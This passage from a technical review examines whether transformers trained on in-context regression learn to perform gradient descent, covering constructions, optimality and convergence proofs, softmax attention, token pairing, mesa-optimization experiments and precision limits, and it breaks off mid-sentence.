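Von Oswald and colleagues trained their layer on prompts with ten examples. Each input had ten coordinates, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the label was a single number without noise. Every prompt had its own regression weight, drawn from a standard normal distribution. They used Adam, a version of SGD that adapts the step size for each parameter, with a batch of 2,048 new prompts at every step. For comparison, they built a second layer by hand from Proposition 1, with $W_0 = 0$ and the learning rate that gave the lowest loss on 10,000 prompts.

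Even the best gradient step leaves a large error on such prompts. For one step from zero with learning rate $\eta$, the expected squared error on the query is

$$\tfrac13\left(10 - \tfrac{20}{3}\,\eta + 2.2\,\eta^2\right).$$

The construction's error is lowest at $\eta \approx 1.5$, where it is about half the error of always predicting zero. Ten noiseless examples determine ten regression weights exactly, so least squares would make no error. A trained layer could therefore have done much better than the construction if its architecture had allowed it.

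The trained and constructed layers performed equally well. On 10,000 validation prompts, von Oswald and colleagues compared the two layers' predictions and the derivatives of those predictions with respect to the query. Each derivative equals the regression weight that the layer has in effect extracted from the prompt. Both the predictions and the derivatives agreed closely across a wide range of training settings.

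Two different algorithms can give the same outputs on the prompts used to compare them, so von Oswald and colleagues also examined the weights. They divided the trained product $W_K^\top W_Q$ by the average of its diagonal entries and multiplied $PW_V$ by the same number. After this rescaling, the matrices looked like the constructed ones.

They then widened the range of the input coordinates, scaled up the regression weights, and drew inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions. The losses of the trained and constructed layers rose together. By the formula above, a learning rate tuned to the original range gives about five times the error of predicting zero once the range doubles. Least squares is exact at any scale, so the similar failure of both layers counts against the trained layer having found something closer to least squares. Repeated application reduced the loss when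 the updates were damped, but without damping both layers diverged quickly.

The layer's weights still came close to the construction when von Oswald and colleagues cut the training data to a fixed set of 128 prompts, reused at every step.

### Why the lowest loss selects a gradient step

A short calculation shows why a linear layer ends up here. Suppose that the values carry the labels and that the key and query matrices together apply a matrix $M$ to the inputs. With $S = \frac1N\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$, the layer's prediction for a query $x$ is $x^\top M S w$, where $w$ is the true regression weight. If $w$ varies equally in all directions, averaging the squared error over prompts and setting its derivative to zero gives

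$$M = \mathbb{E}[S]\;\mathbb{E}[S^2]^{-1}.$$

For Gaussian inputs with covariance matrix $\Lambda$, this becomes

$$M = \Big(\big(1+\tfrac1N\big)\Lambda + \tfrac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Lambda}{N}\,I\Big)^{-1},$$

where $\mathrm{tr}\,\Lambda$ is the sum of the input variances. This is the preconditioner in the one-layer theorem of Ahn and colleagues, who prove that no use of the remaining entries in the weight matrices can lower the loss further.

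In the earlier example with input variances 4 and 1, no single learning rate suited both directions. With ten examples per prompt, the optimal layer uses a rate of $1/4.9 \approx 0.20$ in the first direction and $1/1.6 \approx 0.63$ in the second. On average it recovers 82% of the first component of $w$ and 63% of the second. As prompts get longer, the rates approach 1/4 and 1, and the recovery of both components approaches 100%. The trace term shortens the steps when there are few examples, much as the penalty does in ridge regression.

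Ahn and colleagues exhibit one set of weights that minimises the loss, together with its rescalings. For noisy labels, *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves the stronger result that every minimiser performs one gradient step, provided that inputs and regression weights are Gaussian and vary equally in all directions.

Mahankali and colleagues first rewrite the loss as a constant plus the average squared distance between the regression weights the layer extracts and those ridge regression would give. Ridge regression is the best possible predictor here, so training pushes the layer towards it. The layer cannot match it, because ridge regression requires inverting a matrix built from the inputs, and the layer can only compute a low-degree polynomial. The proof then shows that replacing the ridge solution with the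 gradient step $\eta\sum_i y_ix_i$ changes the loss only by a constant. This holds because rotating all the inputs, or flipping the sign of all the labels, gives an equally likely prompt, so corrections that favour particular directions average out.

The optimal step depends on the distributions of the inputs and of the regression weights. If the regression weights have covariance $\Lambda^{-1}$ instead of varying equally in all directions, Mahankali and colleagues find a preconditioner exactly proportional to $\Lambda^{-1}$. The example's two learning rates are then in the ratio 1 to 4, instead of about 1 to 3.

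The labels matter much less. Mahankali and colleagues also consider training prompts whose labels come from a random nonlinear function, such as a neural network of any depth with random Gaussian weights. They require only that rotating the inputs or negating the function leaves the distribution of functions unchanged. The best linear attention layer still performs one gradient step on a *linear* regression loss, possibly with a different learning rate. They attribute this to the architecture, which cannot use more complicated structure in the labels. A single linear layer has few other ways to use the examples, so finding a gradient step in one is weak evidence that training favours optimisation algorithms in general.

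### From the starting point to the minimum

Zhang and colleagues prove that training reaches this minimum from certain starting weights, which are zero except in two blocks. One is the entry through which labels reach the prediction, which has a positive value $\sigma$. The other is the block of the key–query product that compares inputs, which is $\sigma$ times a matrix of norm 1 with no negative eigenvalues. That matrix can be random, but the starting weights already have zeros everywhere that the final weights do. The theorem also requires $\sigma$ to be small. For ten examples, each with ten independent input coordinates of variance 1, it must be below about 0.55.

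A one-dimensional version shows what the assumption does. Let the inputs have variance 1 and the prompts be very long, and write $a$ for the key–query weight and $b$ for the value weight. The layer predicts $ab\,wx$, the loss is proportional to $(ab-1)^2$, and gradient descent with infinitely small steps follows

$$\dot a = b\,(1-ab),\qquad \dot b = a\,(1-ab).$$

If training starts at $a=b=0.1$, both weights grow until their product is 1. If it starts at $a=0.1$ and $b=-0.1$, both shrink to zero, leaving a layer that always predicts zero. If it starts at $a=0.1$ and $b=-0.09$, both shrink at first and pass close to zero, then grow towards a solution. Zhang and colleagues' assumption excludes the last two cases because it requires the two weights to start with the same sign and size.

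Ordinary random initialization does not ensure matched signs. In the experiments of von Oswald and colleagues, training runs with some random seeds made almost no progress for a long time before the loss dropped suddenly to that of gradient descent. Adding a second attention head removed these delays. Mismatched signs would explain both observations, since a layer with two heads is more likely to have at least one that starts with matched signs. Von Oswald and colleagues left the question to future work.

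The layer learns a fixed preconditioner, adapted to the training distribution and stored in its weights. Zhang and colleagues find that the trained layer is robust to noisy labels, unfamiliar regression weights and, if the prompt is long, unusual queries, but not to a change in the distribution of the example inputs. Because the preconditioner is fixed, quadrupling the variance of the inputs makes the predictions about four times too large. Training on prompts with many different input distributions did not solve the problem for one linear layer, although larger transformers with nonlinear components did better in their experiments.

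The learned weights also depend on the prompt length used in training. With ten inputs of variance 1 and ten examples per training prompt, the learned rate is $1/2.1 \approx 0.48$. Even with unlimited examples in the test prompt, the layer predicts only 48% of the correct value, because its weights still correct for having only ten examples.

### Several steps

The guarantees for deeper networks are weaker. Ahn and colleagues study $L$ linear layers where only the key–query block for the inputs can change, a matrix $A_\ell$ in each layer. For inputs with covariance $\Lambda$ and regression weights with covariance $\Lambda^{-1}$, they consider networks whose matrices are all multiples of $\Lambda^{-1}$. Such a network performs $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent. They prove that the gradient of the training loss gets arbitrarily close to zero within this family, but not that it reaches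 zero there or that any member has the lowest loss.

A zero gradient at a set of weights is weak evidence that training will reach them. In the full weight space, the gradient is also zero for a layer whose matrices are all zero, and Ahn and colleagues show that the loss can have more than one critical point. They identify a global minimum only for two layers, with inputs that vary equally in all directions and symmetric matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$. At this minimum, the model performs two gradient descent steps with a separate learning rate for each coordinate.

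Their experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. They trained three-layer networks on prompts with 20 examples and five-dimensional inputs whose variances differed by a factor of 16 between directions. The matrices $A_\ell$ started with random Gaussian entries. In five runs, each with a different rotation of the inputs, the loss fell almost to zero and all three matrices approached multiples of $\Lambda^{-1}$, whereas plain gradient descent would require multiples of the identity. But the other weights were still restricted so that the network could only perform preconditioned gradient descent. The experiment therefore tests only which preconditioner training finds. When von Oswald and colleagues trained deeper linear networks without the restriction, the networks outperformed plain gradient descent and matched a variant, GD++, that also transforms the inputs at every layer.

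Repeating the same layer makes the theory easier. In *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) apply one linear layer $L$ times in a row. The trainable parameters are the matrix $A$ and a vector $u$ through which the inputs could also influence the label position. At the global minimum, $u$ is zero and $A$ is close to $\Lambda^{-1}$, so the network performs exactly $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent. The paper also proves that training by gradient descent with infinitely small steps ends near this minimum when the inputs have equal variances and $u$ starts at zero.

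Gatmiry and colleagues fix the value weight at 1, which removes the product of two factors that caused trouble above. In the one-dimensional version with very long prompts, each pass then multiplies the remaining error by $1-a$, so the loss after $L$ passes is proportional to $(1-a)^{2L}$. The slope of the loss is zero only at $a=1$, so training cannot get stuck anywhere else, though it slows down as it approaches the solution. They prove a general version of this property, called gradient dominance, which means that the gradient has at least a certain size wherever the loss is clearly above its minimum.

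Their theorem about the minimum requires extremely long prompts. With $N$ examples and $d$-dimensional inputs, it assumes

$$\frac{8Ld^2}{\sqrt N} \le 2^{-2L}.$$

For ten-dimensional inputs and two passes, the condition requires more than 650 million examples in one prompt. Ahn and colleagues needed 20 in their experiments, so the condition probably comes more from the method of proof than from how networks behave.

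Huang and colleagues raise the related objection that Gatmiry and colleagues' theorem does not show that the trained looped network benefits from its additional passes. The theorem guarantees a loss of at most order $d^{5/2}L\,4^L/\sqrt N$, which grows with the number of passes $L$, while a single gradient step already achieves a loss of order $d^2/N$. However, this upper bound is probably loose, because each pass multiplies the remaining error by $I-AS$, which is close to zero for long prompts when $A$ is close to $\Lambda^{-1}$. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem in their own analysis of training, where the layer writes out its successive estimates of the regression weight and reads them back in.

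### Training on the next token

Language models learn to predict every next token of a sequence, which differs from answering a single query in a regression prompt. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) proposes that next-token training also produces a gradient-based optimiser that runs in the forward pass, fitting a small model to the sequence so far and using it to predict what comes next. The paper supports this with a construction for linear attention and studies of trained networks.

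*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examines when training leads to that construction. The training sequences follow the rule $x_{t+1} = Wx_t$, where $W$ is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are complex numbers of absolute value 1, drawn anew for each sequence. One linear attention layer has to infer $W$ from the earlier tokens. Each of its input tokens already contains two neighbouring elements of the sequence. The weights start at zero, except for two blocks that are multiples of the identity.

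Under these assumptions, the outcome depends on the distribution of the first element, $x_1$. If its coordinates are independent, with mean zero and finite moments, training converges to weights that perform one gradient step on the least-squares problem of predicting each element from the one before. Such a distribution keeps the gradients of all off-diagonal entries at zero, so the two blocks remain multiples of the identity throughout training.

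Zheng and colleagues then consider the setting of an earlier analysis in which $x_1$ is always the vector of ones. Its coordinates are no longer independent with mean zero, so the argument about off-diagonal entries fails. Training still reaches the construction if the weight matrices are forced to keep a suitable structure. They prove that without this restriction, the trained layer in general does not perform plain gradient descent. Changing how the sequences begin can therefore alter the learned algorithm, even when the architecture, the update rule $x_{t+1}=Wx_t$ and the training loss stay the same.

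Arriving at the gradient step does not guarantee good predictions either. With one-dimensional tokens, the products of neighbouring elements add up so that the layer predicts

$$\hat x_{t+1} = c\,|x_1|^2\,W x_t ,$$

where $c$ is the product of its two learned weights. The correct answer is $Wx_t$, so the prediction is right only if $c\,|x_1|^2=1$. If every sequence starts at 1 or −1, $c=1$ works perfectly. If $x_1$ has a standard normal distribution, no constant works for all sequences. The loss is lowest at $c = 1/5$, and a sequence that starts at 1 then gets predictions of one fifth of the right size. Zheng and colleagues prove the general result: the learned gradient step recovers the sequences exactly only if $x_1$ satisfies a stricter condition on its moments, which the standard normal distribution fails.

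### Training with the softmax

The convergence theorems above all concern attention without the softmax. When von Oswald and colleagues restored the softmax, a single head no longer matched the loss of gradient descent, even after they tuned the training settings. Two heads came much closer. Each head's key–query matrix was roughly diagonal, and the remaining off-diagonal entries had opposite signs in the two heads. Adding the matrices therefore cancelled these entries almost perfectly and left a diagonal matrix like the one in Proposition 1.

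Small scores explain the cancellation. If the scores are $s_1,\dots,s_N$ with average $\bar s$, and a head multiplies them by a small number $\varepsilon$, the softmax gives example $i$ a coefficient of about

$$\frac1N\big(1+\varepsilon\,(s_i-\bar s)\big).$$

The constant part weights every example equally, whatever the query. A second head with the opposite sign of $\varepsilon$ has the same constant part, so subtracting its output from the first head's leaves only the part that depends on the scores.

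Two heads still had difficulty matching the loss of gradient descent. One reason may be that the subtraction leaves $s_i-\bar s$, whereas a gradient step needs $s_i$. In the worked example of Proposition 1, the scores were 3 and 6 and the labels 2 and 3, so the gradient step used the sum $2\cdot3+3\cdot6 = 24$. After subtracting the average score of 4.5, the sum is 1.5. The difference shrinks when a prompt has many examples and their inputs average out to zero, but it does not vanish with ten examples. If this is the reason, further training would not close this part of the gap, because the layer cannot express the exact step. Layer normalisation also worsened the match with gradient descent, and extra heads helped little in that case.

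Ahn and colleagues prove one result for a nonlinear layer, in which ReLU replaces the softmax and is applied to each score separately. For inputs of equal variance, the optimal matrices match the construction up to scale, with a larger multiplier than before. But the layer does not compute a gradient step on a linear model, because ReLU removes every example with a negative score and so makes the prediction nonlinear in the query.

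### Weights that training misses

Proposition 1 assumes that each token contains both an input and its label. If they arrive as separate tokens, an earlier layer has to combine them first. Von Oswald and colleagues construct weights that make one attention head copy each label into its input's token, with or without the softmax. They then trained two-layer networks on prompts with separate tokens. With a softmax in the first layer, training succeeded, but it took about ten times as long as when inputs and labels were already paired, and it varied a lot between random seeds. Shortly before the loss fell to that of one gradient step, the first layer's output came to depend strongly on the neighbouring token, as expected if the layer had learned to copy.

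Training failed when both layers used linear attention. The paper mentions this failure only briefly and calls its copying results preliminary, so a different optimiser or starting point might succeed. This is still a clear case of training failing to find constructed weights, even though it reliably finds the gradient step in the same kind of architecture.

The starting weights are a likely explanation. In the one-layer network, the useful part of the prediction is a product of two learned factors. In the two-layer linear network it is a product of four, because neither the copying nor the gradient step reduces the loss until the other works. If every factor starts at 0.1, the gradient for each is of order 0.1 in the first network and 0.001 in the second. A softmax layer outputs an average of the values even when all its scores are zero, so some information about the labels reaches the input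 tokens from the beginning, and the second layer can use it.

Parity is an extreme version of the same difficulty. Among random strings of a fixed length, a rule that ignores even one bit gives the right parity exactly half the time, so a network can't do better than guessing until it combines all the bits correctly. Kövér and colleagues found that transformers reliably learn majority, where partial solutions do lower the loss. For strings of three bits, the first bit alone gives the right answer in 75% of cases. The gradient step is like majority in this respect, since any small positive learning rate lowers the error a little and a larger one lowers it further until the optimum.

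The solutions also differ in how precise their weights must be. In the regression problem of von Oswald and colleagues, a learning rate that is 10% off raises the expected error by about 1%, so training can stop anywhere in a broad region around the best weights and still have found the gradient step for practical purposes. Parity weights that must work for strings of every length have no such region.

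A third obstacle is that a different rule may fit the training data just as well. Suppose that every training prompt has the same regression weight, $w=2$. A layer whose values carry the labels $y_i$ then makes the same predictions as one whose values carry $2x_i$, because $y_i = 2x_i$. On a prompt with examples $(1,5)$ and $(2,10)$, query 3 and the learning rate from the earlier example, the first layer predicts $0.05\,(5\cdot1+10\cdot2)\cdot3 = 3.75$. The second does not use the new labels and predicts 1.5, as it would on a training prompt with those inputs. The theorems exclude this shortcut by assuming that a new regression weight is drawn for every prompt, with an average of zero. The vector $u$ in the network of Gatmiry and colleagues would allow such a shortcut, but its optimal value under these conditions is zero.

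A model can memorise a limited set of training problems only if it has enough capacity. One linear layer has too few weights to store 128 regression problems, which is probably why it learned the gradient step from so few. The larger transformers of Raventós and colleagues relied on their training tasks until there were more than $2^{14}$ of them. Von Oswald and colleagues observed an intermediate case in a transformer block with one attention layer and a feed-forward network, trained on 8,192 fixed tasks with a carefully tuned learning rate and batch size. Its error on new tasks first rose sharply, then much later dropped suddenly, almost to the level of one gradient step.

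## What do the constructions assume about the input?

Most of the networks in the previous section received their data in the format that Proposition 1 requires. The proposition assumes that someone has already turned the prompt into a regression problem, and it doesn't show how a network could do this itself. Later constructions and experiments partly show how a network could do this for sequences of numbers, but they show much less for text.

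### What the prompt already contains

Proposition 1 relies on five properties of the input:

- Each token holds an input together with its own label, and the two occupy the same coordinates in every token. The zeros in the key and value matrices can therefore separate them.
- The query token has an empty place for the answer.
- The labels are numbers, which the layer can subtract, scale and add up.
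- Examples and query are distinguishable, because only the examples should contribute to the gradient.
- The number of examples $N$ is fixed in advance, because the projection matrix divides by it.

When $W_0=0$, entering the query as $(x,0)$ handles two of these. The layer can write its prediction over the zero, and the query's own value, $W_0x-y$, is also zero, so it adds nothing to the sum. With any other $W_0$, the query enters as $(x,-W_0x)$. Its value is then $2W_0x$, which distorts the step unless the query is excluded from the sum. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) excludes it with a position-based mask.

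Theoretical work still relies on this format. *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) replaces the query's label with a zero, and *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) adds a coordinate to each token for the label. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reproduces the gradient-step construction but warns against reading it as an explanation of how practical transformers learn in context, because they violate its assumptions.

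Most of the theory also assumes that the examples in a prompt are independent of one another, which is rarely true of neighbouring passages in a text. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, analysed a linear attention model on regression prompts whose inputs are correlated from one position to the next. If the query is independent of the examples, a correlated prompt of length $\ell$ works like an independent one of length

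$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,\ell ,$$

where $\rho$ is the noise variance and $k_2$ measures the correlation, with $k_2=1$ for independent inputs. Suppose that neighbouring inputs have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further position. Then $k_2\approx 1.67$, and without noise 100 examples are worth about 60.

The error falls when the query is also correlated with the examples. In Letey and colleagues' experiments, this gain was modest for linear attention and much larger for softmax attention, which can give more weight to the examples most relevant to the query. Results for linear attention may therefore be least informative about standard transformers on prompts where the query resembles some of the examples.

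### Inputs and labels in separate tokens

In a language prompt, a question and its answer occupy different tokens. The two-example prompt from before, with examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$ and the query 3, then becomes five tokens:

$$(1,0),\quad (0,2),\quad (2,0),\quad (0,3),\quad (3,0).$$

The weights of Proposition 1 now predict zero, because the tokens with inputs contain no labels and so have zero values, while the tokens with labels have zero scores against the query.

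Other weights do not help. A linear layer uses the examples only through the matrix $\sum_i e_ie_i^\top$, which for the two formats is

$$\text{paired: }\begin{pmatrix}5&8\\8&13\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{separate: }\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&13\end{pmatrix}.$$

The 8 is the sum of each input times its label, which the gradient step needs. With separate tokens this sum is missing, because no token contains both an input and its label. Reversing the sign of both labels leaves the second matrix unchanged, even though the correct prediction changes sign. If the regression weights $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely, one linear layer can therefore do no better than predict zero for every query.

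*How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) makes a similar argument, which it calls heuristic, for a single layer that uses ReLU in place of the softmax. But Xing, Xu and Song (2024) find in *Theoretical Understanding of In-Context Learning in Shallow Transformers with Unstructured Data* that two attention layers with a mask over later tokens can learn when inputs and labels are in separate tokens, and that position encodings improve the result by helping to match each input with its label.

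### A layer that copies neighbours together

Proposition 3 of von Oswald and colleagues gives weights for a first layer that restores the pairs. Each token carries its content and a position code, which is a vector with a 1 at the token's own position and zeros elsewhere. The key matrix extracts this code, and the query matrix extracts it and shifts the 1 by one place. The first token's query then scores 1 against the second token's key and 0 against every other key. The value matrix moves the matched token's content into the coordinates that held the position code.

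The proposition pads label tokens to the length of an input. One-dimensional data needs no padding, so the prompt is 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. The first and third tokens copy their neighbours and become $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$, the required examples. But the second and fourth tokens also copy their neighbours and become $(2,2)$ and $(3,3)$, which pair a label with the input of the next example. If these stay in the prompt, the sum of products is 21 instead of 8, and the same gradient step predicts 3.15 instead of 1.2. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest erasing them with a second head.

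The proposition also covers softmax attention, but the scores need scaling up. With five tokens, if the right token has a score of 1 and the other four have scores of 0, softmax gives the right token a coefficient of only 0.40 and each of the others 0.15. Multiplying the scores by ten raises the right token's coefficient to 0.9998.

This layer works only if every label directly follows its input and the position code has at least as many components as the prompt has tokens. It also lets an input token copy from a later token, which causal masking prevents in language models. With masking, a label token can instead copy the input before it.

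Copying uses up a layer that could otherwise perform a step of gradient descent. Two layers can perform two steps on paired tokens, but the two-layer networks that von Oswald and colleagues trained on separate tokens matched only one step. This fits the earlier evidence that their first layer learned to copy.

Von Oswald and colleagues compared losses only on the final query, which is a weak test of which algorithm the network runs. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), which also trains on separate tokens, scores the network's prediction for every example in the prompt, because many regression methods agree once they have seen enough examples.

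### Features for nonlinear problems

Proposition 1 fits only linear functions. In Proposition 2, von Oswald and colleagues put a feed-forward network, or MLP, before the attention layer. The MLP replaces each input $x$ with a vector of features $m(x)$, and the attention layer performs a gradient step on

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N\lVert W m(x_i)-y_i\rVert^2 .$$

The model is still linear in $W$, but it can be nonlinear in $x$. For example, suppose the input-label pairs $(-1,1)$ and $(1,1)$ come from the function $y=x^2$, and the query is 2. Without an MLP, the products of inputs and labels sum to zero, so the layer predicts zero for every query. If an MLP computes the feature $m(x)=x^2$, one step from zero with a learning rate of 1 gives $W=1$ and the correct prediction, 4.

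With the feature $m(x)=|x|$, the step also gives $W=1$ and fits both examples perfectly, but it predicts 2 instead of 4. Proposition 2 holds for either feature, so which answer the network gives depends on the MLP, whose weights are the same for every prompt. The construction therefore explains how a network could fit a nonlinear function once it has suitable features, but training has to find those features.

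Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on sine waves $y=a\sin(x+\varphi)$, with a new amplitude $a$ and phase $\varphi$ for every prompt and ten examples each. This family becomes linear with only two features, since

$$a\sin(x+\varphi) = (a\cos\varphi)\sin x + (a\sin\varphi)\cos x .$$

The experiment compared a fully trained network with one whose attention layer was fixed to the constructed gradient step, so that training could change only the part that computes the features. The two networks made similar predictions before and after the attention layer. However, the MLP in the experiment processed each example's label along with its input, whereas the proof of Proposition 2 leaves labels unchanged. The features in the experiment could therefore depend on the labels, which gives the MLP a larger role than it has in the proposition.

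### Sequences without labels

*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* does not use ready-made examples. The abstract for a workshop version divides mesa-optimization into two steps, constructing an internal learning objective and solving it by optimization. Proposition 1 covers only the second step, but in the later experiments a network given plain tokens has to do both.

The networks learned to predict the next element of sequences from simple dynamical systems. A hidden state evolves by $h_{t+1}=Wh_t$ plus noise, where $W$ is a random orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection). Each sequence has a new $W$, so the network has to infer the dynamics from the sequence so far to predict well. In the simplest task, the network receives the whole state at each time. In the second, it receives only a few linear combinations of the state's coordinates. In the third, the state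 passes through a random nonlinear network before each step.

For the first task, the internal objective is least squares on neighbouring elements,

$$L_t(\Phi)=\tfrac12\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\lVert s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2 .$$

Each element is the label for the previous one. The paper's construction performs a gradient step on this objective using tokens $(\Phi_0s_t,\;s_t,\;s_{t-1})$, which hold an initial prediction, the current element and the previous element. *How do Transformers perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (2024) proves that one gradient step is optimal in a related setting, and it also starts from combined tokens. It describes the assumption that earlier layers form these tokens as strong.

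#### Do early layers build the tokens?

The experiments support this assumption for these tasks. The main networks had seven softmax attention layers, MLPs and layer normalisation, and each input token contained a single observation. After training, a linear probe (a linear regression that predicts a quantity from a network's activations) recovered the previous observation almost perfectly from the first layer's output, but its error rose quickly for observations further back. The first layer's attention maps explain both results, since the heads attended to the current or the previous token at every position, whatever the sequence contained.

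When the networks received only part of the state, the first layer collected earlier observations, and the probe recovered the preceding four. Each observation had 5 components and the hidden state had 15, so without noise at least three consecutive observations are needed to determine the state. For the nonlinear task, a probe could read the transformed state from features in early layers. In both cases the network computed the kind of input that the least-squares construction would need, although the researchers had not supplied it.

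The softmax in these networks also appears to be for copying. The researchers replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear attention layer trained to imitate it. For high-dimensional data, this barely affected the predictions, except in the first layer, which linear attention could not imitate well. The two-layer networks of von Oswald and colleagues likewise needed the softmax in the layer that copies.

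#### What happens after the pairing?

When the researchers supplied the combined tokens themselves, a single linear layer learned the constructed gradient step almost exactly. For deeper networks, the paper proposes a different algorithm. The early layers gradually transform the current element $s_t$ into

$$\Big(S_{t-1}S_{t-1}^\top+\tfrac1\lambda I\Big)^{-1}s_t ,$$

where the columns of $S_{t-1}$ are the earlier elements and $1/\lambda$ is the strength of a ridge penalty. One gradient step on inputs transformed in this way gives the ridge regression solution.

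Probes for this vector became more accurate with depth and with sequence length, as did probes for the next element. The result for the next element is weak evidence, because any network that improves its prediction layer by layer would produce it. The result for the vector is more specific, but a successful probe shows only that the activations contain a quantity, not that later layers use it. The prediction errors of the seven-layer networks were also close to those of seven steps of the proposed algorithm. On the partially observed and nonlinear tasks, the algorithm matched the networks only after the researchers gave it suitable features, namely several past observations joined together or the nonlinear transformation that had generated the data.

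A test on ordinary regression prompts gives better evidence that the networks pair neighbouring tokens. The networks had learned to form pairs from sequences where every neighbour is a valid label. The researchers tested them, without further training, on prompts of alternating inputs and labels, $x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2,\dots$, where pairing neighbours also produces false pairs $(y_i,x_{i+1})$. As examples were added, the networks' error rose briefly before it fell. Least squares showed the same rise when it received every neighbouring pair, including the false ones. In the five-token prompt above, the false pairs are $(2,2)$ and $(3,3)$, and they lower the least-squares prediction from 4.8 to 3.5. The networks' predictions improved considerably when the researchers trained one extra token to stand between examples, leaving the network's weights unchanged.

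The result also depends on using a new $W$ for every sequence. In a control experiment that used the same $W$ throughout, neither the weights nor the probes showed evidence of the proposed algorithms. Even a one-layer network did far better than a gradient step, because it had stored $W$ in its weights and didn't need to infer it.

### From a question to a regression problem

Suppose a prompt states the capitals of France, England and Spain and then asks for the capital of Germany. A language model will probably answer "Berlin". To explain this answer in terms of gradient descent, we first have to say what the inputs, labels and loss are.

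With the obvious choice of country vectors as inputs and capital vectors as labels, a gradient step from $W_0=0$ predicts $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x)$, a linear combination of the vectors for Paris, London and Madrid. Further steps change only the coefficients, so no number of steps will produce the vector for Berlin unless it happens to be such a combination. In the regression problems, enough examples determine the answer, but these examples contain no information about the name of Germany's capital. The model must have learned the name in training, and the prompt can only indicate that the name is wanted.

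Gradient descent could still play a part if earlier layers prepared the right vectors. Imagine that the vector for every capital equals its country's vector plus the same displacement $o$, and that $W_0$ is the identity matrix. The error on each example is then $x_i-(x_i+o)=-o$, and a gradient step moves the prediction for Germany from $x$ to

$$x+\Big(\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i x_i^\top x\Big)\,o .$$

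If the number in brackets is 1, the prediction is Berlin. The step has found the relation that the examples share, and it would have found a different displacement if the examples had paired countries with their currencies. But most of what this prediction requires happens in the earlier layers. They filter out the words "the capital of", match each country with the right city, and supply vectors in which the same displacement leads from every country to its capital, including Berlin, which the prompt does not name.

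Propositions 2 and 3 show that a transformer can in principle compute features and form pairs, and the experiments on dynamical systems show that it can learn to do both in training. But in those experiments, the two members of each useful pair were always a fixed distance apart, the data were already numerical vectors, and the loss was squared error. In text, an answer may be several tokens long, and its distance from the question varies. The constructions do not show how a network would find the pairs in text, or why its features would make the relation between question and answer linear.

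The language experiments in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* address this only indirectly. The researchers trained small transformers on the Pile, a collection of English text and code. All the networks had softmax attention in the first layer. The later layers used softmax attention, linear attention or a new "mesa-layer", which solves a ridge regression exactly at every position. Networks with mesa-layers predicted text better than those with linear attention. They essentially matched the softmax networks at two layers and came closer to them at four. In a one-layer model, the researchers replaced the copying layer with a fixed shift that combines neighbouring tokens, and the mesa-layer again did as well as softmax attention.

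These comparisons show that solving regression problems inside a network is useful for predicting text, but not that softmax networks actually solve such problems, as the paper acknowledges. The first softmax layer learned to copy from nearby tokens, as in the synthetic tasks, but over a range of distances and in more complicated patterns. The attention maps indicate where the copied information came from, but not which parts of it, if any, later layers used as inputs and labels.

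## How do limited precision and depth restrict the constructions?

The constructions assume exact arithmetic and as many layers as the algorithm has steps, but real networks round every number and have a fixed depth. A standard transformer can still approximate a gradient step under these limits, but running gradient descent to high accuracy is much harder, especially when the regression problem is badly scaled.

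Precision matters because a gradient step multiplies activations together. In Proposition 1 with $W_0=0$, each example contributes its label times its input times the query. All three come from the prompt, so the network cannot store any of them in its weights. Linear attention performs both multiplications exactly. It multiplies the input by the query to get the score, then multiplies the score by the value, which contains the label. In a standard transformer, the softmax distorts the scores, and the feed-forward network only applies a fixed function to weighted sums of a token's entries. These components can only approximate a product of activations.

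### The construction of Akyürek and colleagues

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, constructed weights for the standard architecture, with softmax attention, GELU feed-forward layers and layer normalisation. Inputs and labels arrive in separate tokens, and the construction writes the regression weight itself into the activations. It uses four basic operations, each of which takes one layer:

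- *mov* copies entries from one token to a later one.
- *aff* adds up entries of a token with fixed coefficients, plus a constant.
- *mul* multiplies two groups of entries in the same token, treating them as matrices.
- *div* divides entries by the absolute value of another entry.

A gradient step on a single example takes nine operations. The table shows them for the example $(1,2)$ and the query 3, with an initial weight of 0, a step size of 0.1 and no penalty on large weights.

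| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the input into the label's token | mov | 1 |
| Multiply it by the initial weight | aff | 0 |
| Subtract the label | aff | −2 |
| Multiply this error by the input | mul | −2 |
| Write down the initial weight | aff | 0 |
| Include the penalty term | aff | −2 |
| Compute the new weight | aff | 0.2 |
| Copy it into the query's token | mov | 0.2 |
| Multiply it by the query | mul | 0.6 |

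The second step needs no *mul* because the initial weight is a constant. For the next example, the current weight is an activation, so this step needs *mul* too.

Akyürek and colleagues' construction processes one example at a time, so it needs more layers for longer prompts, whereas Proposition 1 uses all the examples in a single layer. At eight or nine layers per example, the 40 examples in their experiments would require more than 300 layers. Their main trained network had 16 layers, so it cannot have been running this construction on the whole prompt.

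They also construct a transformer that performs ridge regression by updating the inverse of a matrix after each example. With 16-dimensional inputs, that matrix has 256 entries, and each token vector must have room to store them. Yet trained networks came close to ridge regression on such problems with token vectors of length 32. The construction gives a sufficient size, but training evidently found a more compact solution.

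#### Multiplying with a nonlinearity

The *mul* operation relies on the curvature of the GELU function near zero, where

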